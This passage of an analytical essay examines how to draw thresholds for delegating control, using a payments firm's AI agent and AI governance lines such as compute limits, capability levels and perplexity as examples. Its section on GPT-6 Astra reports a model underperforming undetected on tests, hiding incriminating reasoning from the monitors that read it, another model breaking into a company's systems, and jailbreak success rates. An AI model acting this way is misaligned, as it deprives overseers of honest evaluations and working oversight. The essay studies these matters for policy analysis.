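A precise time limit would remove this unfairness but introduce another. Endicott, in a thesis chapter called *The Impossibility of the Rule of Law*, discusses the right to a trial "within a reasonable time" in the European Convention on Human Rights. A limit that suited shoplifting would be too short for a stock market fraud, and one that suited the fraud would give prosecutors far too long to deal with a shoplifter. Such a limit is arbitrary in the sense that it doesn't reflect the reasons for having one. He says the same about defining a rave as an event that emits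 a certain number of decibels at a certain distance for a certain number of minutes. Officials would end up controlling some concerts they should leave alone, failing to control some they should, or both.

Rules and standards are each arbitrary in their own way, so calling a line arbitrary doesn't settle which to use. The firm has to judge which kind of arbitrariness does more harm. When control shifts in small steps, I expect the unpredictability of a standard to do more harm, because a manager who inherits the instruction "keep review at a reasonable level" can always decide that one point less is still reasonable.

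Standards also require people to think about how to apply them, an advantage that cost comparisons leave out. Jeremy Waldron's *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* defends standards with the example of a "reasonable speed" law that came before an Ohio court in 1917, and his *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* suggests that words like "reasonable" may show more respect for people's intelligence for this reason. He also gives the objection that a driver and a police officer may apply the same word differently. A reviewer at the payments firm who has to ask whether an invoice looks odd is more likely to notice a forgery than one who only compares the amount with $5,000, but the auditor may disagree about what counts as odd.

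The firm could use both a fixed threshold and judgement. American states usually prohibit driving above a fixed blood alcohol level, however well the person drives, and also prohibit driving when alcohol has made it unsafe, whatever the level. Likewise, the firm could require review of every payment above $5,000 and of any smaller payment that an employee questions. Employees could then add reviews, but no manager could reinterpret the $5,000 rule to avoid one.

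### What to measure

A rule needs a quantity that people can measure, which is rarely the thing they care about. Lawmakers who worry about impaired driving, for example, limit blood alcohol. Blood alcohol is a good substitute because police can measure it in minutes, and drivers can stay under the limit only by drinking less or waiting, which is what the lawmakers wanted.

The share of actions reviewed is a worse substitute. Suppose the firm's line is 75%, and people review 7,000 of the agent's 10,000 actions, or 70%. If the agent starts to log 2,000 confirmation emails as separate actions, and a reviewer approves them all in a few minutes, people have reviewed 9,000 of 12,000 actions. That brings the firm back to 75%, though no payment has had any more attention than before.

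A limit tracks the harm more closely if it applies to the total amount of money that could leave the firm for good before a person checks. With 2,500 unreviewed payments a month, a limit of $5,000 per payment allows monthly losses of up to $12.5 million. If the bank refuses to release more than $200,000 of unreviewed payments a day, that limits the firm's loss directly, and splitting invoices doesn't get round the cap.

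Labels are risky substitutes because their meaning can change. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) discusses *United States v. Watson* (1976), in which the Supreme Court upheld a postal inspector's warrantless arrest of a man for possessing stolen mail. The Court relied partly on an old common-law rule that officers need no warrant if they have probable cause to believe that someone has committed a felony. Justice Marshall replied in dissent that "felony" used to cover far fewer crimes. Under the common law, even kidnapping was only a misdemeanour, a lesser offence. As the word came to cover many more crimes, the same rule let officers make many more arrests without a warrant.

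The payments firm would have this problem if it exempted "approved suppliers" from review. If the purchasing department later relaxed its test for approval to save paperwork, it would also reduce review, probably without realising it. The firm could write the test into the exemption, so that nobody could change the test without changing the exemption.

### Where to put the number

Kolber asks us to imagine a hundred women lined up by height and someone who has to mark where the tall ones begin. One person might count the tallest 10% as tall and another the tallest 40%, and neither is mistaken, because nobody has told them what the line is for. If its purpose is to find people who can reach a particular shelf, the line is easy to draw.

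He thinks American juries often have no purpose to guide where they draw the line. A jury may have to decide whether a reckless driver who killed someone is guilty of manslaughter or murder, and the difference is one of degree. Courts usually don't tell jurors what sentence each verdict carries, so jurors can't ask which sentence the driver deserves. A firm makes the same mistake when it asks managers whether an agent is "low-risk" without telling them that low-risk agents may pay suppliers overnight unsupervised.

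A firm that knows what a line is for can estimate the effects of drawing it at different points. Lawmakers have sometimes done this by moving a line and measuring the result. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration studied the effects when California and Illinois lowered their blood alcohol limits from 0.10 to 0.08 grams per decilitre, and did so again when Utah lowered its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 at the end of 2018 (*Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law*, 2022).

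The US board that investigates transport accidents found that Utah's rate of fatal crashes was 19.8% lower in 2019 than before the change (NTSB, 2022). In the rest of the country it was 5.6% lower. If Utah would otherwise have followed the national trend, the new limit cut its rate by about 15%.

Much of the effect probably came from people who had no contact with the police. NHTSA found that more than 22% of those who drank had changed their behaviour once the law took effect, most often by making sure they had a sober ride home. Arrests did not jump, with 8,828 in 2016 and 8,512 in 2019. Moving a line can change what people do on both sides of it, so the firm shouldn't assume that a new limit will affect only the payments between the old limit and the new one.

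The evidence comes from one state and one year, and the NTSB had been recommending a limit of 0.05 since 2013. The later figures are less encouraging. The Utah Department of Public Safety's *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) counts 27 alcohol-related road deaths in 2019, 67 in 2022 and 47 in 2023. Utah's population grew over that period and road deaths rose across the country during the pandemic, so the increase doesn't show that the lower limit stopped helping, but the first-year gain may be a poor guide to the long run. The results also don't show whether 0.04 or 0.06 would have been better than 0.05.

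### What a misplaced line costs

In the review example, the best place to stop is *n* = 25, and a small miss hardly matters. The net value is V(*n*) = *n* − 0.02*n*², so drawing the line *d* points above or below 25 reduces the net value by 0.02*d*² units.

| Where the firm stops (*n*) | V(*n*) | Lost compared with the best line |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 20 or 30 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 15 or 35 | 10.5 | 2 |
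| 5 or 45 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 100, with no line | −100 | 112.5 |

A firm that misplaces its line by 10 points loses 2 of the 12.5 units available. A firm with no line that goes on to the end loses 112.5, about 56 times as much. In this example there is a strong reason to have a line and only a weak reason to prefer one point to its neighbours, as Holmes said. An hour's meeting to choose between 74% and 75% would cost more than the choice is worth over several years.

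This comparison assumes that a firm without a line would go on to 100, but it might use good judgement and stop at 25. If those are the only two possibilities, a line misplaced by 10 points is still worth having as long as the chance of going to 100 is more than 2 in 112.5, or about 1.8%. For a line misplaced by 20 points, the chance has to be above 7%. A firm that has never reversed a cut should put its chance much higher than that.

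### When the loss is a cliff

All this assumes that costs rise gradually. Suppose instead that removing each point of review saves 1 unit and does no harm until, at some value of *n*, the firm loses 200 units at once. This might happen when criminals notice that a whole category of payments goes unchecked. The firm believes that this value lies between *n* = 40 and *n* = 60 but has no idea where in that range.

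If the firm stops at 40, it gains 40 units. If it stops at 30, it gains 30, which is 10 less. If it stops at 50, it saves 50 units but has an even chance of having passed the cliff, so the expected value is 50 − 100 = −50, which is 90 less than at 40. With gradual costs, a ten-point error in either direction loses 2 units, but here going ten points too far is nine times as bad as stopping ten points too soon, and the middle of the range is a bad compromise. The firm should draw the line at the near edge and spend its effort on finding that edge.

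If the firm knows even less, and the cliff could be anywhere from 0 to 100, each further point saves 1 unit but adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 200, an expected loss of 2. On these figures, the firm shouldn't take the first step until it has learned more, perhaps by running the agent on a copy of the payment system where no money moves.

A sharp threshold is much easier to deal with when everyone knows where it is. If an insurer requires people to review at least 60% of a firm's payments, the firm should set its own minimum a little above 60%, so that a miscount doesn't end its cover.

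### One cut or a sliding scale

Lawmakers also create cliffs by attaching a large consequence to a small difference. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), which Kolber discusses, a man had offered to trade an automatic weapon for cocaine. The Supreme Court held that he had "used" the gun in a drug crime, which carried a minimum sentence of thirty years, although by his account he had neither fired it nor threatened anyone with it. Under a slightly narrower reading of "used," he would have faced a far lighter sentence.

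Kolber calls a law *bumpy* if a small change in the facts sometimes changes the outcome dramatically and sometimes not at all, and *smooth* if gradual changes in the facts lead to gradual changes in the outcome. Many American states used to refuse all compensation to accident victims who were even slightly at fault. Someone who suffered $100,000 of harm and was 5% to blame got nothing. Most states have since moved towards dividing the loss by fault, and in the purest version the same person gets $95,000. If a jury wrongly puts the blame at 6%, the error costs the victim $1,000.

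Kolber (2016) points out in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* that the distinction between smooth and bumpy laws is separate from the one between rules and standards. "Drivers must take reasonable care" is a vague standard, but a driver who falls just short of it may owe full damages. A 20% tax on every dollar of profit is a precise rule, yet the amount owed rises smoothly with profit.

Sharp thresholds also encourage people to move to the favourable side. In 2013 the economists Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied income tax records in Pakistan, where crossing certain thresholds raised the tax rate on a person's whole income instead of only on the part above the threshold. They found unusually many taxpayers just below the thresholds and unusually few just above. Many others stayed above, even though reporting slightly less income would have left them with more money. So a cluster just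 below a line shows that some people are responding to it, but people may also be responding where there is no large cluster.

The payments firm can check its own records for a cluster of invoices just under $5,000. If the monthly number between $4,500 and $5,000 has risen from 40 to 95 since the exemption began, while the number between $5,000 and $5,500 has dropped from 38 to 12, some suppliers or staff are arranging invoices to avoid review.

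A sliding scale would remove the reason to keep a forged invoice just below a review threshold. Suppose a firm's invoices are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000, its reviewers catch every forgery they see, and they have time to review half the invoices. The firm could review every invoice above $5,000, or it could pick invoices at random, with a chance of review that rises steadily from 0% for the smallest to 100% at $10,000. Both methods require the same amount of work.

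| | Review all above $5,000 | Chance rises with the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Share of invoices reviewed | 50% | 50% |
| Share of money reviewed | 75% | 67% |
| Most a forger can expect from one invoice | Almost $5,000 | $2,500 |

The sharp cut covers more of the money, so it is better against honest mistakes, which don't depend on where the line is. The sliding scale is better against someone who knows the system, because the best a forger can do is send a $5,000 invoice with an even chance of success.

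A forum post titled *brackets are a bad way to regulate* recommends replacing legal thresholds with mathematical functions for quantities that vary continuously. Its example is American cocaine law, where a trafficker caught with 499 grams faces no mandatory minimum sentence and one caught with 500 grams faces a minimum of five years. A function would treat those two people more alike, but lawmakers would still have to decide how steeply the sentence rises and whether weight is the right thing to measure. Eisenberg's *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* finds that lawmakers' choice of what to measure is open to dispute, which makes smoothing harder than it seems.

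Kolber doesn't think smooth laws are always better. He concedes that police officers can easily apply the felony line in *Watson* on the street, and that a better line for that purpose would be hard to find.

A sliding scale has a further weakness for a firm that hands over control gradually. A manager can make it slightly less steep every month without ever crossing a line. The firm could use the scale to decide which payments a reviewer checks, and add one fixed limit that applies whatever the scale allows, such as the bank's daily cap on the total value of unreviewed payments.

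## The lines drawn so far for AI systems

Governments and AI developers have faced the payments firm's problem on a much larger scale. Some of their lines depend on how much computation went into training a model, some depend on what the model can do, and some reserve particular decisions for people. As with a speed limit, we can ask what each line's number or phrase stands in for, whether anything really changes at that point, how anyone would notice that the line had been crossed, and what happens next.

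### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer may contest this with evidence about what the model can do, and that the Commission may also designate models itself. Crossing the threshold therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer.

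Compute is a useful proxy for capability because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. The exact threshold is a matter of convention. For example, the same system has a lower threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model, which the Commission first proposed setting at 10²² operations and then set at 10²³, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records.

A fixed compute line also becomes outdated. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations needs about 3.7 × 10²³, far below the line. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, unremarkable models cross it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission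 hadn't committed to one.

Detection depends on the developer, who must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this duty covers the planning stage, because developers have to allocate chips long before a large training run. A developer is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, but can plan to stop just below it, at 9.9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations.

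A firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. If the firm can't find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations instead. On the face of that test, four firms in a row could each add 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ in total, without any of them taking on those duties.

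Crossing the EU line brings extra safety assessments and duties to reduce risk. It doesn't stop the training run or the release.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, sets its line ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, a proxy for the ability to bear the cost. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses much the same definitions. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore at nine times the EU line but below the California and New York lines. The United States has no equivalent federal line, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described legislation in Congress as largely stalled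 at the end of November.

### Capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases existing risks. A Critical model could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI presents this level as a real change rather than a convenient point on a scale.

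In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. These definitions are close to the harm people fear, but "many" in the first is vague in the way "heap" is. Three such systems are presumably too few to make a model Critical, and three hundred are presumably enough.

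OpenAI tests its own models. An internal group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice. Tests can also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for writing exploits, but the answers may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI's assessment also relied on experts, who watched Astra turn previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into a working attack on the computer running it.

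A model could score below a capability line because its developer tested it half-heartedly or because it did badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to. The framework's remedy is to find a test that gets around this or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic also have lines for the speed of AI research. Anthropic's safety policy, rewritten in 2026, sets the line at a sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. One of OpenAI's Critical indicators is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, Anthropic's line corresponds to 10 weeks and OpenAI's to 4. At one generation every 4 weeks, a developer that waits three months to confirm the pace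 will have built three more generations. OpenAI therefore pairs this indicator with an earlier one, the arrival of a superhuman AI research scientist.

The word "attributable" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Suppose progress runs at 2.4 times its old pace. If extra chips and staff alone would have raised it to 1.5 times, AI contributed a factor of 1.6, which is under the line. If they would have raised it only to 1.1 times, AI contributed about 2.2, which is over. For example, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's measure of progress in basic training accelerated steeply in 2026, and that the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment and only partly to automation. People outside a lab can't easily check how much of a speedup came from AI.

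### What happened when Astra crossed the line

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. GPT-6 Astra was the first test of that rule.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A different unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave OpenAI another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest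 models meant for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold, while smaller-scale training continued.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It gave only a small group of testers access to the advanced cybersecurity functions, with wider access for defenders to come later.

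The line clearly had some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of its work, and its monitoring now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%.

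But OpenAI never fully halted development. It could answer that before 1 September it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and that the rule lifts the halt as soon as OpenAI has specified the right safeguards. Both answers fit the text. The text required little, though, since OpenAI itself drew the line, ran the tests, wrote the standard for continuing and decided that it had met that standard.

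The safeguards had weak points too. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, so the real figure could be much lower. A more serious problem is that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. This made one of the main safeguards less dependable in the release where it was most needed, and it makes the perfect score in the simulations somewhat less reassuring.

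"Critical" worked more like a trigger for a set of checks than a point where OpenAI would stop. OpenAI measured capability, but much of its response was to restrict permissions. A limit on what the model may do, and for whom, now separates ordinary users from Astra's most dangerous abilities.

### Decisions reserved for people

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The fear is that a machine might act on a false alarm. This line is less arbitrary than most, because a launch order is a single act and either a person or a machine gives it.

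An AI system could still sift the warning data, rank the options and recommend one before a president gives the order. With ten minutes to decide, the president may then have formal authority but little real authority. Either country could hand much of this work to AI without breaking its word. Neither lets the other inspect its command system, and the statement sets out no consequences for a breach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes that the White House has since taken steps to set up an AI incident hotline with China. A hotline would help either side ask what had happened, but it would not help them check the answer.

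For other weapons, the usual phrase is "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The expert group in those talks had until the governing treaty's 2026 review conference to formulate the elements of an agreement. Liu and Xu found that the phrase still had no universally accepted definition and was not part of international humanitarian law. The United States has criticised the phrase as subjective.

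The phrase expresses the worry that nobody will be responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people. One definition that Liu and Xu cite asks whether people can make informed choices in time to influence what the system does. The time they have can be measured. An officer who approves 20 targets an hour has three minutes for each, and one who approves 120 has 30 seconds. An army can raise the number gradually while a person still approves every strike, so a treaty that required only human approval would do little. A minimum time per target would be precise but as arbitrary as any speed limit, and only the army would have the records to show whether it complied.

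### Proposed red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits that AI must never cross. Its examples include AI control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission. Many of these concern particular uses, so they don't require a numerical threshold. But governments must still negotiate the exact wording, and the weapons talks have stalled at that stage. A month before the deadline, OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

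OpenAI wants AI developers to share a numerical limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes basing it on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers would agree not to go below a chosen value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as unsure as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68.

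One advantage of perplexity over compute is that it falls when training becomes more efficient, even if the developer uses no more chips. For that reason, a METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks it is much better than compute alone. But companies test on different texts, so a 0.70 at one may not equal a 0.70 at another. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* also reports that Pachocki concedes step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering the number. A developer could therefore stop basic training at 0.71 and put the rest of its budget into reasoning. Since OpenAI did not predict which abilities would appear at which values, nobody knows whether 0.70 marks a real change.

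Others want a ban, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar describes the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a different kind of line, under which rival states would sabotage any country's "aggressive bid" for AI dominance. It lists defining escalation thresholds among the hard unsolved problems. If those thresholds are vague, one government might attack a data centre that another thought was within the rules.

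### Precision and closeness

| Line | How precise it is | How close it is to the real concern |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations | High, for anyone with the training records | Low, and lower as training gets more efficient |
| Perplexity | High within a company, low between companies | Moderate, since it misses later training |
| Doubling of research speed due to AI | Low, because it needs a guess about progress without AI | High, if the fear is runaway research |
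| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Moderate, and dependent on expert judgement | High |
| Human decision to use nuclear weapons | High on who gives the order, low on who shaped it | High |
| Meaningful human control | Low | High |
| Ban on AI that people cannot control | Very low | Very high |

Most of these lines trade one quality for the other. The nuclear line does fairly well on both because it names an act that is rare, distinct from other acts and easy to describe. Lines that name acts might also work for other kinds of delegation, but rule-makers have drawn few of them for AI.

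### Why few lines limit delegation

The payments firm could hand everything over to its agent without coming near most of the lines above, because they are based on the model itself and not on how much a firm lets it do.

One reason is that a regulator can keep track of tens of large models, but not of every company that changes an approval setting. Developers also write rules for what they control, and they earn more when customers delegate more. OpenAI's framework also leaves out slow handovers because a risk becomes a tracked category only if it would lead to thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and only if its harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A loss of control that builds up through thousands of small permissions, each of which somebody could still withdraw, doesn't easily qualify until it is nearly complete.

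Some limits on delegation exist. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, nobody may act on a match from certain biometric identification systems until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Which systems count as high-risk is still partly unsettled, because the guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 were a draft (Mayer Brown, 2026). Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, and the one that most directly limits delegation is a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei has suggested that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

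The number of days is conventional, but a fixed wait has the advantage of slowing development proportionally more as development speeds up. If a generation takes 20 weeks, an extra 14 days lengthens the cycle by 10%. If it takes 4 weeks, the same wait lengthens it by 50%, and a 60-day wait makes it about three times as long. A developer could weaken the limit by running other work during the wait, or by calling a new model an update of the old one. Critics in the Common Dreams report think the whole proposal is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

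The best argument for more limits like this is that harm depends on a system's permissions as well as its capabilities. A mediocre agent with access to a firm's bank account can do much more harm than a Critical model that can only suggest text to a careful reader. A limit on permissions still works when a capability test fails, for example because the model underperformed on purpose. A bank, a cloud provider or an auditor can also enforce it from outside, which is hard to do with a limit based on estimated research speed.

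However, one limit on unreviewed actions can't suit every firm. Leaving 40% of actions unreviewed may be reckless in a hospital, while reviewing the other 60% may be wasteful in a warehouse. Firms can also meet a human-review quota with people who just click "approve", and in some cases the quota would make things worse. In the Anthropic test that planted dangerous commands, the automated classifier caught far more of them than people did, so a law that required human review instead of the classifier would have let more through. A limit on delegation can also hold back useful work, including work on safety. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* cites an Anthropic project on an open safety problem in which its models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time.

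These objections are strong against a general quota for human review but weaker against limits on specific acts, such as moving more than a set amount of money before a person can stop the transfer, or starting to train a successor. Regulators can describe such acts precisely, and the acts are close to what people fear. Regulators could then use a capability line to decide which systems need the limits, so that a bookkeeping tool doesn't face the same rules as Astra.

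## Holding a line against someone who advances in small steps

A limit can be precise, easy to measure and in the right place, and still fail because somebody wants to get past it. In most of the examples so far, the payments firm drifts towards less review without anyone intending to end it. Now suppose the head of purchasing does intend to end it. He knows the board would refuse if he asked outright, so he asks for one percentage point, waits, and asks for another. The mechanisms Volokh lists still help him, and he can time his requests to exploit them.

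### Salami tactics

*Salami tactics* are a way of gaining something large through a series of advances, each too small for the other side to resist. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrates them in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), with a boy whose parents forbid him to go into the water. The boy sits on the bank with his feet in the water. If his parents let that pass, he stands up, then wades, then wades deeper, with an argument for each stage. Before long his parents are only asking him to stay where they can see him.

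The tactic works because most commitments are vague about small violations. A government that has promised to defend its border won't start a war over a few drunken soldiers who stray across it, but usually nobody knows how serious a trespass must be for the promise to apply. An opponent can test this limit with an act it can disown, such as stopping one convoy or flying one aircraft over the border. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident and withdraws without losing face. Otherwise it repeats the act on a larger scale and treats the first one as a precedent.

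At the payments firm, the agent might pay new suppliers without review one weekend, and the head of purchasing might call it a configuration error. He changes the setting back if the finance manager objects, but if she says nothing, he describes unreviewed weekend payments as existing practice in his next report.

Salami tactics can also fail. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union gradually increased its military presence in Cuba without realising that there was a limit to what the United States would tolerate, and that this led to the missile crisis of 1962.

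### Why "none" is easier to defend than "a little"

Two sides may both recognise a place to stop even if neither can say exactly where an advance becomes intolerable. In an earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such a place a *focal point*, meaning one that the parties expect each other to recognise without having agreed on it. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two of them couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is a better time than 11:40 only because each person expects the other to think of it.

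A focal point helps a defender because an opponent can believe that the defender will stop retreating there. Schelling imagines the United States letting the Soviet Union take California and then promising to fight for the rest. He argues that nobody would believe this promise, though a promise to fight at the Mississippi would be slightly less implausible than one to fight at any other line in between.

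"None" is often the strongest focal point on a scale. Schelling's example in *Arms and Influence* is poison gas in the Second World War. The two sides could have used gas only against soldiers, or only when defending, but without talks neither could be sure which limit the other had in mind. A complete ban was clear without explanation. If a partial limit has to settle how much, where and against whom, and each question has four plausible answers, there are 64 possible partial limits, compared with one complete ban.

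Nuclear weapons are the standard case of a simple rule that has held. No state has used one in war since August 1945, although the smallest have had yields similar to those of the largest conventional bombs. In the 1960s the US Army had a nuclear warhead with a yield of 10 to 20 tons of TNT, and the largest conventional bomb the United States has since used in combat has a yield of about 11 tons. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to end the taboo on atomic weapons so that they could be used like any others. The taboo survived, and by 1964 President Johnson was saying publicly that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. Fear of retaliation and moral revulsion also explain the restraint, and nobody can measure how much the simplicity of the rule contributed, because there is only one history to look at.

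In the review example, though, a firm that holds to "none" by keeping full review gives up the 12.5 units it would gain by stopping at 75%. If the firm might fail to hold the line at 75% and slide to no review, which is worth −100 units, then keeping full review is better only when the chance of that slide is above 12.5 in 112.5, or one in nine.

### How often small seizures meet resistance

In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman compares a robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint with one who grabs it and bets that the owner won't fight to get it back. He calls the second strategy a *fait accompli*, a limited gain that someone takes without permission in the hope that the other side will give way rather than escalate. His article *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) counts 112 successful land grabs of this kind between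 1918 and 2016, far more than the cases in which a state obtained territory by threats.

How much resistance a state meets depends on what it seizes. Altman found 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only the one in the Falklands led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend any of the victims. Seizures on land are more dangerous. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his new book on 175 attempted conquests, miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. Altman also cites two clashes between nuclear powers, in 1969 and 1999, as reasons to take the strategy seriously.

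These figures don't give the chance that any particular victim will resist, because states choose targets where they expect little trouble. Colas (2022), a US Army officer, notes in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* that most seizures since 1990 have been of places with no garrison. The figures also cover war more reliably than milder forms of resistance. The most useful finding for a defender, which Colas takes from Altman's research, is that a vigorous military response while the seizure is under way is often enough to make it fail.

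Altman's cases are mostly single seizures, whereas salami tactics involve a series. The cases can show how victims respond to one slice, but a defender also has to decide which slice to fight over.

### A game with twenty slices

In a simple example, a defender holds 20 slices, each worth 1 to him, and a pusher tries to take them one at a time. The defender can give up each slice or resist. Resisting at any point takes 5 from his total and stops the pusher for good, but it doesn't bring back the slices he has already lost.

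When the pusher tries to take slice *k*, the defender still holds 21 − *k* slices. If he resists then, he is left with 21 − *k* − 5, or 16 − *k*.

| When the defender resists | Slices kept | Left after the cost of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | 20 | 15 |
| Slice 5 | 16 | 11 |
| Slice 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Slice 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Slice 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Slice 20 | 1 | −4 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

The defender loses 5 by resisting, 1 with each slice he gives up, and 20 in all if he never resists. Resisting at any point up to the fifteenth slice is better than never resisting, and resisting at the first is best. But waiting for one more slice always loses him only 1. He is like the self-torturer, except that someone else is turning the dial. If he weighs the 5 against only the next slice, he will never resist. He should weigh it against everything the pusher would go on to take.

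Even someone who does this sum correctly may leave the resisting to a successor. A manager who expects to move on after four more slices loses 4 by giving in and 5 by resisting, so five such managers in a row could give away all twenty slices. The same thing happens if the slices belong to different people. If twenty departments have one slice each, each loses more by resisting alone than by giving up its slice, although together they could stop the advance at a loss of 0.25 each. The pusher therefore gains by taking from one department at a time, and the departments can protect themselves by agreeing beforehand to defend whichever one comes first.

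The one good reason to wait is that the pusher may stop on his own. A defender who gives up a slice loses 1 for certain but saves the 5 if no further demand comes, so waiting is worth it when the chance of the pusher stopping is above one in five. Defenders can easily keep hoping for too long. If a pusher had a 25% chance of stopping after each slice, he would take ten slices without stopping only about 6% of the time, so a defender who has lost ten should have lowered his estimate long ago.

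### Stated lines, tied hands and reputations

Defenders can make giving in worse for themselves. Suppose the manager who expects to leave after four slices has told the whole firm that she will refuse the first one. If she went back on her word, she would lose standing worth 3 to her. She would then lose 7 by giving in and 5 by resisting, so she resists. If the pusher can work this out, he may never ask, and she keeps all 20 slices without the loss from resisting.

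Where the line is drawn also matters, because a pusher can safely advance up to it. If she draws a line at the sixth slice and he respects it, she ends up with 15, the same as if she had fought over the first slice.

Declaring a line is a weak way to hold it. Schelling argues that nobody can make a real commitment by purely verbal means, and that a commitment someone could cancel with a declaration would have been worthless anyway. Altman warns that a clear declared policy does not always prevent faits accomplis. A threat also has to come with an assurance that it won't be carried out if the other side stops. If the finance manager plans to restore full review whatever the head of purchasing does, he has nothing to gain by stopping at her line.

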